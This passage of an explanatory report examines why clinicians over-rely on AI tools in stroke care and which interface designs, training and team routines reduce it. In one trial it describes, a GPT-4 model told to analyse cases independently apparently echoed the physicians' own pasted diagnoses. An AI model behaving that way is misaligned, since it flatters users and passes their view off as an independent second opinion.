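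A doctor can have too many tasks even when none is urgent, so workload is a separate problem from deadlines. Earlier research on automation found overreliance mostly among people doing several things at once, but Rosbach and colleagues note that it also appears when people have a single task. They cite a suggestion that the effort of checking the tool's output also matters. If so, a heavy workload would be more dangerous when a doctor is using a CT perfusion volume than when responding to an LVO alert, which is easier to check.

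*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* covers a haemorrhage study in which radiologists' median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the software flagged a bleed that was not there, and by 1 minute 5 seconds when it missed a real one. The increase suggests that these radiologists were checking the output. A registrar who is covering the ward, the emergency department and the referral line may not have time to check, and might accept the output or ignore it instead. No stroke study shows which is more common.

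### Inexperience

Among the proposed causes, inexperience has the most consistent evidence. In the aneurysm study and the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers followed wrong outputs most often. In pathology, specialists with more years in the field gave the software less weight. In the autism study, when the tool was wrong, participants who had not finished their medical training got none of four cases right, while those who had finished got four of six.

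Seniority offers only some protection against wrong advice. In Jeong and colleagues' stroke study, the false marks misled a third-year neurology resident most, while a first-year radiology resident resisted them as well as the neuroradiologist did. The study had only five readers, so these differences may reflect individual habits. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestions were wrong.

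Experienced clinicians can also fail to use correct advice. In the autism study, fully trained clinicians were right in 56% of the cases where the tool was right, compared with 69% for trainees. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experts may trust their own view of a case too much to use good advice. Each percentage is based on 16 decisions, so the difference could be due to chance.

In stroke care, clinicians often lack the experience to check the software's advice, most clearly when a junior doctor is on duty at night in a hospital without a stroke specialist. *External Validation of e‐ASPECTS Software for Interpreting Brain CT in Stroke* found that the software may detect more early damage than experts but also raises more false alarms, and that it failed to process about 10% of scans. The paper advises using the software only to help experienced readers, who can recognise a stroke, a bleed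 or a mimic for themselves, which a junior doctor alone at night often cannot do.

But the least experienced readers in the aneurysm study also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Barring junior readers from using the software to protect them from its mistakes would also take away this help.

In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 bleeds on emergency head CTs, six of which the software flagged. The software also wrongly flagged 101 scans, 37 of them from patients in whom doctors were trying to tell a bleed from a blocked artery. If the residents had accepted 15% of the false flags, as Jeong and colleagues' readers did, they would have reported about 15 bleeds that did not exist, five or six of them in patients who might have needed thrombolysis, and caught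 at most six additional real bleeds. This is only an illustration, because the 15% comes from a different task. Having a senior colleague check the flagged scans could keep most of the benefit and prevent most of the harm, but a small hospital may not have one available at night.

### Trust in the tool

People rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, according to research from the early 1990s that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Their own results partly fit this explanation. Pathologists who felt confident in their unaided estimates gave the software slightly less weight, and those who felt confident while using it gave it more. The second link is hard to interpret because agreeing with the software may have made the pathologists more confident.

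Two research teams designed their experiments on the assumption that trust matters. The mammography researchers began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct findings before the test. Neither experiment had a comparison group without this introduction, so neither can show how much it contributed to readers following wrong advice. A hospital does much the same thing when it introduces a tool by demonstrating its best cases.

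*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in an American network that reads scans remotely. They had used a haemorrhage-detection tool that gave many false alarms. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two (3%) trusted it when it disagreed. Only four (6%) admitted to looking less closely at scans the tool had marked as negative.

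These survey answers describe what people think they do. Someone who skims a scan after a negative result without realizing it will not report it. The aneurysm study gives weak evidence that this happens. Many participants assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Some also said that having a result on the screen encourages complacency. In stroke, the equivalent would be assuming that a patient has no LVO because the software gave no alert.

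Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether the tool's advice is wrong. In the autism study, participants rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that language models could make automation bias more likely because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, an effect it describes as plausible but not directly tested.

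The evidence supports the view that trust in a tool leads clinicians to follow its wrong advice, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. If a new product works well in its first month, a stroke team may well trust it too much, at least until false alerts accumulate.

### Fear of blame

A doctor may follow advice she doubts because overriding it would look bad if the patient came to harm. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists (32%) felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software. One wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding from the software even if they did not believe it.

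Such fears have some basis. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a hypothetical malpractice case. A cancer patient was harmed after her doctor either accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended chemotherapy dose. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how closely the doctor's actions matched what a reasonable doctor might have done.

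When the system had recommended the standard dose, American adults rated the doctor 5.45 for accepting the recommendation and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the system had recommended an unusual dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting it about the same.

Clinicians therefore seem to face pressure only to accept advice that looks like standard care, and wrong advice in stroke can easily look that way. For example, a program may recommend thrombolysis for a patient who meets every criterion on paper but whose weakness follows a seizure. A doctor who rightly suspects the seizure would have to reject a recommendation that resembles the guideline, and on this evidence others would judge her more harshly if her decision turned out badly.

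But the experiment measured how observers judge a doctor, and the survey measured how radiologists feel. Neither shows whether fear of blame makes clinicians follow wrong advice, or how often. When that fear does affect them, the usual result may be an extra test. For a suspected aneurysm, an extra test costs money and causes worry, and in acute stroke it can also delay treatment by minutes.

### When a tool that misleads people still helps

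Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. When a tool gives them correct advice they are right in 92%, and when it gives them wrong advice they are right in only 60%. If p is the share of cases in which the advice is correct, their accuracy with the tool is:

92p + 60(1 − p)

This is higher than 80 only if p is above 0.625. The tool helps if it is right in more than 62.5% of cases and does harm if it is right less often. For other figures, with U for accuracy unaided, C with correct advice and W with wrong advice, the break-even point is:

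p = (U − W) / (C − W)

| Share of cases in which the tool is right | Doctors' accuracy with the tool | Change from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0% | −4.0 points |
| 62.5% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 85.6% | +5.6 points |
| 90% | 88.8% | +8.8 points |

If the tool is right 90% of the time, then among 1,000 patients it leads to 108 more correct decisions when its advice is right and 20 more wrong ones when it isn't. A hospital manager might conclude that overreliance does not matter, because refusing the tool to avoid the 20 wrong decisions would also mean losing the 108 correct ones.

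This argument justifies adopting the tool but not ignoring overreliance, because clinicians don't have to accept the 20 wrong decisions to get the 108 correct ones. The wrong decisions also tend to be concentrated among particular patients. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time for 900 of the patients but only 50% of the time for the other 100, who have clots in smaller arteries or could not lie still in the scanner. Accuracy for those 100 patients falls from 80% to 76%, but the hospital's average doesn't reveal this because overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89%.

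AI advice can also make clinicians' estimates more accurate on average while making the decisions that depend on them worse. In the pathology experiment, the software reduced the specialists' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 cases, the specialists moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the software, which made the decision right in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

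The break-even point also depends on the hospital. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, readers using stroke software found 16 more strokes in every 100 patients who had one, and raised about five more false alarms in every 100 who did not. If a missed stroke and a false alarm count equally, the software improves overall accuracy when more than about 23% of patients have had a stroke. But the study used an unusually high share of difficult scans. Readers found no more of the larger strokes with the software, because they had already found them all without it. In the hospital's records, only about a quarter of strokes were difficult to detect. With that mix, and no gain on the other strokes, readers would find only about five more strokes in every 100 stroke patients, and the break-even point would rise to about 47%.

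Many emergency departments scan plenty of people whose dizziness or numbness isn't caused by a stroke, so the share of scanned patients who have had one could well be lower than that. The software might still be worth using there, because missing a stroke is usually worse than a false alarm that a second look can correct. The trade-off is different for bleeds, because missing one before thrombolysis can be fatal.

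The simple formula also assumes that doctors working alone would do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong. The tool does more harm if it fails on scans that people find easy. Suppose doctors alone would be right in 95% of the cases where the tool is wrong and 80% of the others. Wrong advice would then lower their accuracy by 35 percentage points instead of 20, and the tool would have to be right about 74% of the time for doctors to do as well with it as without it.

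For the autism tool, no break-even point exists, because participants did slightly worse with correct advice than with none, probably by chance. For the trainees alone, the formula gives about 95%, but this rests on the four decisions in which the tool misled them every time. The break-even point cannot be calculated for the mammography experiment because its figures include no unaided readings. Very few studies report all three numbers the formula needs, so a hospital that wants to know whether a stroke tool helps its own doctors will usually have to guess at least one.

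By the same arithmetic, attempts to reduce overreliance can raise or lower doctors' overall accuracy. If a tool is right 90% of the time, and doctors learned to check it well enough to be right in 70% of the cases where its advice is wrong, their overall accuracy would rise from 88.8% to 89.8%, provided their accuracy with correct advice stayed at 92%. If this also made them so suspicious of the tool that their accuracy with correct advice fell to 88%, their overall accuracy would instead fall to 86.2%.

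## Which interface designs reduce overreliance?

A good interface leads clinicians to reject more of a tool's wrong outputs without rejecting many more of its right ones. In an experiment with hospital clinicians, withholding doubtful outputs prevented some errors. Among lay volunteers, making people think before they saw the tool's answer reduced overreliance. Explanations, which many guidelines on ethical AI call for, have done little to reduce it. None of these experiments involved stroke teams, so applying their results to stroke care involves some guesswork.

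### Explanations

An explanation shows what led a tool to its output, for example by colouring the part of a scan that influenced the result most. If the colour falls on a surgical clip instead of an artery, the doctor has a reason to ignore the tool's alert. This works only if the explanation reflects how the tool produced its output and the doctor examines the explanation.

Image-reading networks are too complex to follow directly, so developers often approximate them with simpler models. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes research in which three networks sorted brain MRI scans by stage of dementia. All three were more than 82% accurate, but the explanation software marked partly different brain regions for each. A doctor who saw only one of these maps could not tell whether it showed the disease or a quirk of the network.

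Many users don't examine explanations closely. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, which can make them trust it more when it is wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest clinical test. It gave clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without. Compared with clinicians working unaided, a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations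 did not reduce this harm.

In a smaller study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of what had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, but the difference between the last two was small enough to be chance. These averages don't show how accurate the neurosurgeons were on the scans the AI misread.

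Explanations might reduce underreliance more than overreliance. In a Danish trial that Hildt reviews, software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts, which came without explanations. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with false alarms and too little training, but no study has investigated the cause.

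An explanation in a stroke tool would typically be a coloured patch on the plain CT. This adds no steps, but it may make a wrong output more convincing. In the South Korean MRI experiment described earlier, the software outlined each suspected stroke, and doctors still accepted its false marks in about 15% of readings. Opening the scan at the slice where an artery seems to stop would probably help more than a coloured patch, because doctors can check the artery themselves.

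### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely an output is to be right, so a doctor can check a 60% alert more carefully than a 95% one. This helps only if the percentages are well calibrated.

A display calibrated at one hospital may be badly wrong at another. In the first section's example, an LVO product's alerts were right 73% of the time when 30% of patients had a blockage, and 42% of the time when 10% did. If the developer calibrated the display at a hospital with the higher rate of blockages, doctors at a hospital with the lower rate would see 73% beside alerts that were false 58% of the time.

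The confidence display must also be calibrated for different kinds of patient. The tool in the previous section's example was right for 95% of 900 patients but only 50% of 100 harder cases. Showing "90% confident" for everyone would closely match the tool's average accuracy but be far too high for the 100 harder cases, whose results most need checking.

There is little evidence that people use confidence percentages well. One design that Buçinca and colleagues tested on lay volunteers added "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the system was unsure. The volunteers did no better with it than with an explanation alone. No study seems to have tested a confidence display on stroke doctors.

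For CT perfusion, a range might be more useful than a percentage. Core volumes from different products can differ by 15 to 20 mL, so a display could show a core of 62 mL as "45 to 80 mL". A doctor would then see that the true core volume could be on either side of a 70 mL limit. The range would also need calibrating, so if the developer claims that it contains the true volume nine times in ten, someone has to check that it does.

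### Withholding doubtful outputs

In selective prediction, the tool withholds its output when its confidence is too low and displays a message telling the clinician to decide alone. This prevents the clinician from being misled by any withheld output that is wrong. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians who receive no output decide as well as they would if the hospital had no AI.

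*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the doubtful ones. A patient could have several conditions at once, so a clinician might see predictions for pneumonia and heart failure but none for chronic lung disease.

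The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or the software withheld it.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Untreated despite needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the unnecessary treatment that the wrong predictions had caused. It did not help the patients who went untreated, who are probably at greater risk in this illness than those treated unnecessarily. The overall gain from 50% to 55% is also uncertain, because Jabbour and colleagues tested each group against the unaided decisions, not against the other group.

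The clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although the researchers had tried to prevent this. After the three cases without AI, and before seeing any predictions, clinicians in the selective-prediction group had to tick a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the one without. In either case, the clinicians had just seen the tool's answers about the other conditions, so the missing answer stood out in a way that it would not in a hospital without AI.

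Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool seemed more prone to this mistake. Their rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points when the software withheld a prediction, compared with 2 points among those with experience. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The software in this experiment was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real tool doesn't have the correct diagnoses, so it will show some wrong predictions.

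If withholding an output makes doctors less accurate, a tool should do it less often than the simple theory suggests. The previous section's break-even formula can allow for this if H, doctors' accuracy when the tool withholds its output, replaces their accuracy without any tool. With C and W again standing for their accuracy with correct and wrong advice, the tool should show its advice if its chance of being right exceeds:

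(H − W) / (C − W)

With that section's figures, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 50% if H is 76% instead of 80%. A developer who ignored the effect of withholding advice would therefore hide some that would have helped.

Stroke software often reports several findings together, which makes the same misreading likely. Suppose the screen shows "no bleed" and an ASPECTS of 9, with nothing under large vessel occlusion because the program was unsure. A tired doctor may take the blank as a third reassuring result. The screen should show what remains unknown and what to do about it, for example "Arteries not assessed. Open the angiogram." This wording is a reasonable inference from the experiment, but the researchers did not test it.

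### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes users reason for themselves before they accept advice. Clinicians used it before AI, through checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 lay volunteers.

The volunteers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the right ingredient. Two of the designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. The other three each used a different form of cognitive forcing. Volunteers had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

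When the suggestion was wrong, volunteers picked the ingredient to remove as follows.

| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people with no AI still did far better. Across all the questions, cognitive forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct with it and 56% without. Judging from the averages, it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Cognitive forcing therefore seems to have prevented some correct answers as well as some wrong ones. The two effects cancelled out in this test because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

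None of the three forcing designs clearly beat the others. Volunteers tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When an answer counted as correct only if both the ingredient and its replacement were right, cognitive forcing clearly helped only that group. Stroke doctors may be more motivated than paid online volunteers, but they may be no more willing to do extra thinking during a night shift.

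*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether physicians should consult an AI before or after forming their own view. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other group first wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then saw the AI's answer and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

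Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only ordinary reference sources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

The trial did not measure overreliance, so it does not show that asking doctors to answer first fails to reduce it. The AI alone scored close to 90%, well above the unaided doctors, so a doctor who copied it would have done well. Everett and colleagues did not report separately on the answers the AI got wrong, where an independent first judgement should help most. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after the doctors saw the AI's view.

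In the trial, physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the input included them, and 3% of the time when it did not. Physicians may therefore mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent second opinion.

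A stroke hospital that adopts this design with a language model should not give the model the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own, because telling the model in the prompt to ignore the doctor's answer is not enough.

Imaging software needs a different arrangement, because an LVO alert is useful only if it arrives early. The app could still sound an alert at once and prompt the team to open the scan, but hide the marked artery until the doctor has tapped "blocked", "not blocked" or "cannot tell". For ASPECTS, she could enter her own score before seeing the software's. The team needs a rule for what to do if the two differ.

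Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, suggest placing a short checklist beside a survival estimate, where physicians record the other factors and expert opinions they have considered. They did not test the checklist, and busy doctors might learn to tick the boxes without thinking. Patients may prefer doctors to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. Lay participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* expressed this preference without prompting, though it is evidence about trust rather than accuracy.

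### Outcome estimates instead of recommendations

A tool can report the patient's estimated chance of independence with and without thrombectomy (for example, 30% and 18%) instead of recommending the procedure. The clinician then has to weigh the estimates herself, which should make her less likely to accept a wrong answer without thinking.

Wording alone can affect how much people rely on an AI tool. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions stayed unbiased.

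An experiment in cancer care was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 32 physicians 12 versions of an invented patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw the results of an invented randomised trial, in which patients on treatment "red" survived longer without their disease worsening than patients on "blue". They chose a treatment, then saw a model's estimates of how this patient would do on each, with no recommendation.

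In one version, the patient matched both the trial and the model's training data, but the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment. Twenty-one of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. When the model also predicted worse side effects with red, 28 (88%) switched. The physicians made these choices before seeing any information about how the model had been trained or tested.

The physicians let the model's prediction outweigh a randomised trial, although they had no way yet of knowing whether it differed from the trial average for good reasons. Switching was not necessarily wrong, because a prediction for one patient can justifiably differ from a trial average, and the study did not define correct answers.

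The two experiments probably differed because one output needed more interpretation than the other. A flag describes a situation without indicating how to respond, whereas two survival curves side by side indicate a treatment almost as clearly as a recommendation does.

For stroke, showing the chance of recovery both with and without treatment still has an advantage over showing a single prediction. A doctor who sees only a 10% chance of recovery may mistake a poor outlook for a lack of benefit from treatment. But showing both figures requires a model that estimates treatment effects, which few stroke tools do, and the cancer study suggests that doctors will follow the estimated difference even when the model is wrong.

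### Links to the source

Doctors are more likely to check an output if checking is quick. A tool can help by linking each claim to the note, scan slice or measurement it came from.

Cleveland Clinic has built a stroke tool on this principle. Tenecteplase, a drug for thrombolysis, has more than 20 contraindications (reasons not to give it), and some may be hard to find in a patient's old notes. Cleveland Clinic's *LLM-Based Tool Shows High Accuracy in Flagging Contraindications to Stroke Thrombolysis* describes NeuroGlimpse, which uses a language model to search the 30 most recent notes and list possible contraindications, each with its source note and author.

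The developers ran NeuroGlimpse on the records of 388 people whom stroke specialists had assessed remotely in March 2025, to find contraindications to thrombolysis. Two neurologists searched the same notes without seeing its results. NeuroGlimpse found 93 of the 98 contraindications they had identified (94.9%) and raised 91 other flags, giving it a positive predictive value of 50.5%. A doctor who accepted every flag would be wrong about half the time and would deny thrombolysis to some patients who could have it.

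The links make this error rate more tolerable. Every flag led to the right note, and there was only about one flag for every two patients. A doctor could also quickly dismiss many of the false flags. Twenty-eight of them appeared because the program flagged any mention of a low platelet count, as it had no access to the laboratory results. Eight of the 91 were real contraindications that both neurologists had missed.

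A link helps only with what the tool has flagged, so it could not help clinicians catch the five contraindications the tool missed. Cleveland Clinic reports a negative predictive value of 100%, but that figure is rounded. It covers 26 possible contraindications for each of 388 patients, and nearly all of them were absent, so software that flagged nothing would have scored 99%. The program also did not read medication lists, so an empty report cannot rule out a blood thinner that appears only there.

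The hospital that built the tool ran the study using past records, and did not test whether doctors open the links. In a real emergency, a doctor might act on the flag without reading the note, in which case the design would not prevent overreliance.

### Blocking or marking cases outside the validated scope

Before giving an answer, software can check whether the case falls within the scope it was validated for. A perfusion program could check for patient movement and for scans that ended too early, and a treatment program could check for a missing onset time. If a case fails the check, the software can withhold the result or show it with a warning.

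The cancer experiment had discouraging results for warnings. In one version, the patient did not meet the trial's entry criteria, and the model showed no benefit from the red treatment. Twenty-three of the 32 physicians changed their choice after seeing this result. Hussain and colleagues then told them that the model had not been trained on any similar patient. The physicians became less confident, but only three changed their treatment choice. In another version, the model predicted worse side effects with the blue treatment, and nine physicians changed their choice after the same kind of warning. Most physicians could not describe the information they had just read about the model's testing.

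The order may explain part of this, because the physicians had already seen the prediction and acted on it when the warning appeared. A stroke tool should therefore show the warning first, or hide the prediction until the physician has acknowledged why it may be wrong. Nobody seems to have compared these options in clinicians.

Blocking an unreliable number prevents a doctor from anchoring on it, but doctors can mistake the missing result for an all-clear, as they seem to have done in the selective-prediction experiment. LVO software should distinguish "analysed, nothing found" from "not analysed". A product cleared for two arteries could also list the ones it does not cover beside every negative result, so that nobody assumes it has ruled out an occlusion in an M2 branch.

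These checks are imperfect too. In the study described earlier, RAPID's built-in warning flagged 37 of the 60 perfusion scans that a radiologist judged unfit or usable only with caution. A doctor who relies on the warning may examine the scans it misses less carefully than she would have without it. No automatic check can detect that a relative has given the wrong time of onset.

### The seconds each design adds

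A few of these studies measured time, so their results can be compared with the harm caused by delay in stroke. In the pooled trial data cited earlier, each hour of delay before blood flow returns lowers the chance of independence by about 5.2 percentage points, or 0.09 points a minute. Thrombectomy raises that chance by about 18 points. A design that slightly delays every patient's treatment is therefore worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong refusals of thrombectomy.

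| Extra time | Recoveries to independence lost per 1,000 thrombectomy patients | Wrong refusals it must prevent to make up for this |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 57 seconds | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 92 seconds | 1.3 | 7.4 |

In the experiment with lay volunteers, the forced wait was 30 seconds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before the AI took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

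LVO software with the pooled sensitivity of 87% would miss 130 of 1,000 blockages. The design would have to prevent about seven of those patients from going untreated to justify even the 92-second delay. This assumes that the whole delay postpones treatment and that each minute of delay does the same harm.

The delay in practice could be much shorter. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case and typed full answers, while a stroke doctor would only tap a button. LVO software also takes one to three minutes to produce its result, and she could look at the angiogram during that time if it is already on her screen. In the Houston trial, the alert often arrived before doctors could open the scan. At such a hospital, the request for her own reading must not delay the call to the thrombectomy team.

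Confidence figures, coverage notes and outcome estimates add only the time needed to read them, but this time was not measured in the experiments described above. Withholding an output may slow people down. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the software withheld a prediction (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17).

Cleveland Clinic's program returns its list of contraindications in about 30 seconds, so it could run while the patient is in the scanner without causing delay. The study did not measure the extra time needed to check a flagged note, but searching the whole record by hand would usually take longer. The hospital is planning a randomised trial to measure the time from arrival to thrombolysis with and without the tool.

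## What can training and team routines achieve?

Experiments in flight simulators suggest that training helps people reject wrong advice from automation but doesn't help them notice problems the automation has missed. Team routines can guard against missed problems, as long as someone reads the scan without relying on the software. GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a large Chinese trial, found fewer new strokes and heart attacks at hospitals that received AI software along with training, but it can't show how much the software and the training each contributed.

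### What users need to know about a tool

Doctors need to know what their own product does, which requires more specific training than a general course on AI. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, published comments from the British and Irish Association of Stroke Physicians in *Artificial intelligence (AI) software to help clinical decision making in stroke*. The association described the current use of AI in stroke as "not primarily diagnostic". It valued the tools for sharing images remotely and alerting clinicians early, and acknowledged that the evidence on their accuracy was poor. A new registrar who receives only a login and a phone app may not realise any of this.

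For an LVO product cleared for two arteries, the essentials fit on a card.

| What to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Moves suspicious scans up the queue and alerts the team. Does not diagnose. |
| Coverage | The end of the internal carotid artery and the M1 segment. Not M2, and not the arteries at the back of the brain. |
| Typical errors | Misses some clots even in the arteries it covers. Raises false alerts for movement, calcified clots and narrowed arteries. |
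| No alert | The score was below the threshold, the clot is in another artery, the analysis failed, or the images never arrived. |

Other tools need different cards. A card for CT perfusion should warn about movement, old strokes and very early scans. A card for an outcome-prediction tool should state which treatment the prediction assumes.

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review from cancer care, lists training on "situation-specific reliability" among possible ways to prevent automation bias. This means teaching when a tool fails as well as how often. A registrar who knows that her software doesn't cover M2 knows to look there when no alert comes. She couldn't work out which patients to worry about just from knowing that the software finds 87% of blockages.

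*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, argues that junior doctors should use AI only with training and oversight, because they stand to gain the most from correct output and lose the most from wrong output. Consultants should have the training too, because the study also found an improvement of 42.6 points among emergency medicine specialists on subtle cases and concludes that experience is not a sufficient safeguard.

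### Does training reduce overreliance?

In a flight-simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. These participants performed better than a control group, according to *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of AI in hiring that reviews earlier research. But Skitka and colleagues reported that the training reduced only errors of commission. Participants still missed events that the automation had failed to report.

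One likely reason is that wrong advice gives people something to check, while a missing alert does not. If the same holds in stroke care, training would do more to stop doctors accepting a false report of a bleed than to stop them overlooking a blockage the software missed. However, results from a flight simulator may not apply in an emergency department, where a patient's symptoms may prompt the doctor to look again.

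Brief written warnings seem to have had little effect on clinicians' decisions in the respiratory-failure and cancer experiments described in the previous section. Neither experiment included practice with a tool that made mistakes, followed by feedback on which mistakes the clinicians had missed.

Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, propose simulations with deliberate AI errors. They did not test the idea, and their paper is about sepsis, not stroke. Such sessions need not take long. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care physicians each took part in a simulation lasting about an hour.

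A stroke department could build a drill from 20 of its own old scans and show each with the software's output, some of it deliberately wrong. The errors should be plausible, because those were the ones that misled readers in the South Korean MRI study, and some should be missing alerts. If half the outputs were wrong, doctors might learn to distrust a tool that is usually right. Two wrong outputs in 20 would match a tool that is right 90% of the time. That is too few to judge any one doctor, but 15 doctors would give 30 readings of wrong outputs, enough for a rough idea of how the department does. The department should also count how often doctors reject correct outputs, because otherwise a drill that only made them suspicious would look successful.

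In another flight simulation covered by *Check the box!*, participants showed less automation bias when they were held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A hospital could apply this by reviewing whether doctors reached the right decision. Asking doctors to justify each disagreement with the software would instead add to the fear of blame that already pushes some clinicians to follow it.

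### Routines that work with any software

Having a second person look at the same output is not enough to prevent overreliance. The flight-simulator experiment that tested training also compared crews with people working alone, and both were equally prone to automation bias. A second doctor who starts from the software's result may repeat the first doctor's mistake.

Suppose the software misses 130 of 1,000 blockages, and a doctor who reads those 130 scans without knowing the software's result misses 20% of them. That leaves 26 patients with an undetected blockage. If she knows that no alert came, looks less carefully and misses half, the number rises to 65. Both figures could be higher in practice, because the clots that software misses are often in small branches that people also find hard to see.

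Software can enforce an independent reading by asking for the doctor's judgement before showing its own result, but a team can also ensure one without such software. The simplest rule is that nobody stands down the stroke team until a doctor has read the angiogram. The team can still start preparing as soon as an alert arrives, while someone checks the images.

The hospital also needs to name, in advance, the person who settles a disagreement. "Discuss if in doubt" is little use to a registrar working at night who thinks she sees a blockage that the software has not flagged. In a small hospital, this person will probably be the stroke consultant on call at the thrombectomy centre. The Catalan hospitals described earlier had a similar arrangement, in which a stroke neurologist assessed patients by video.

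Nguyen and colleagues also propose an independent first assessment, checks for contradictions and time-outs. In stroke, a team could pause whenever the output conflicts with the examination or another scan, and ask what could explain both findings. Such conflicts include a severe deficit with no alert, an alert on the left side of the brain in a patient whose left arm is weak, and a reported core of 0 mL when the plain CT shows dead tissue.

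A two-minute delay lowers a thrombectomy patient's chance of independence by about 0.17 percentage points, according to the pooled trial data used earlier. That harm is small compared with the benefit of catching a wrong refusal, but a team that paused for every patient would delay many of them for no benefit. Preparations for a transfer should continue during the pause.

### A severe deficit and no alert

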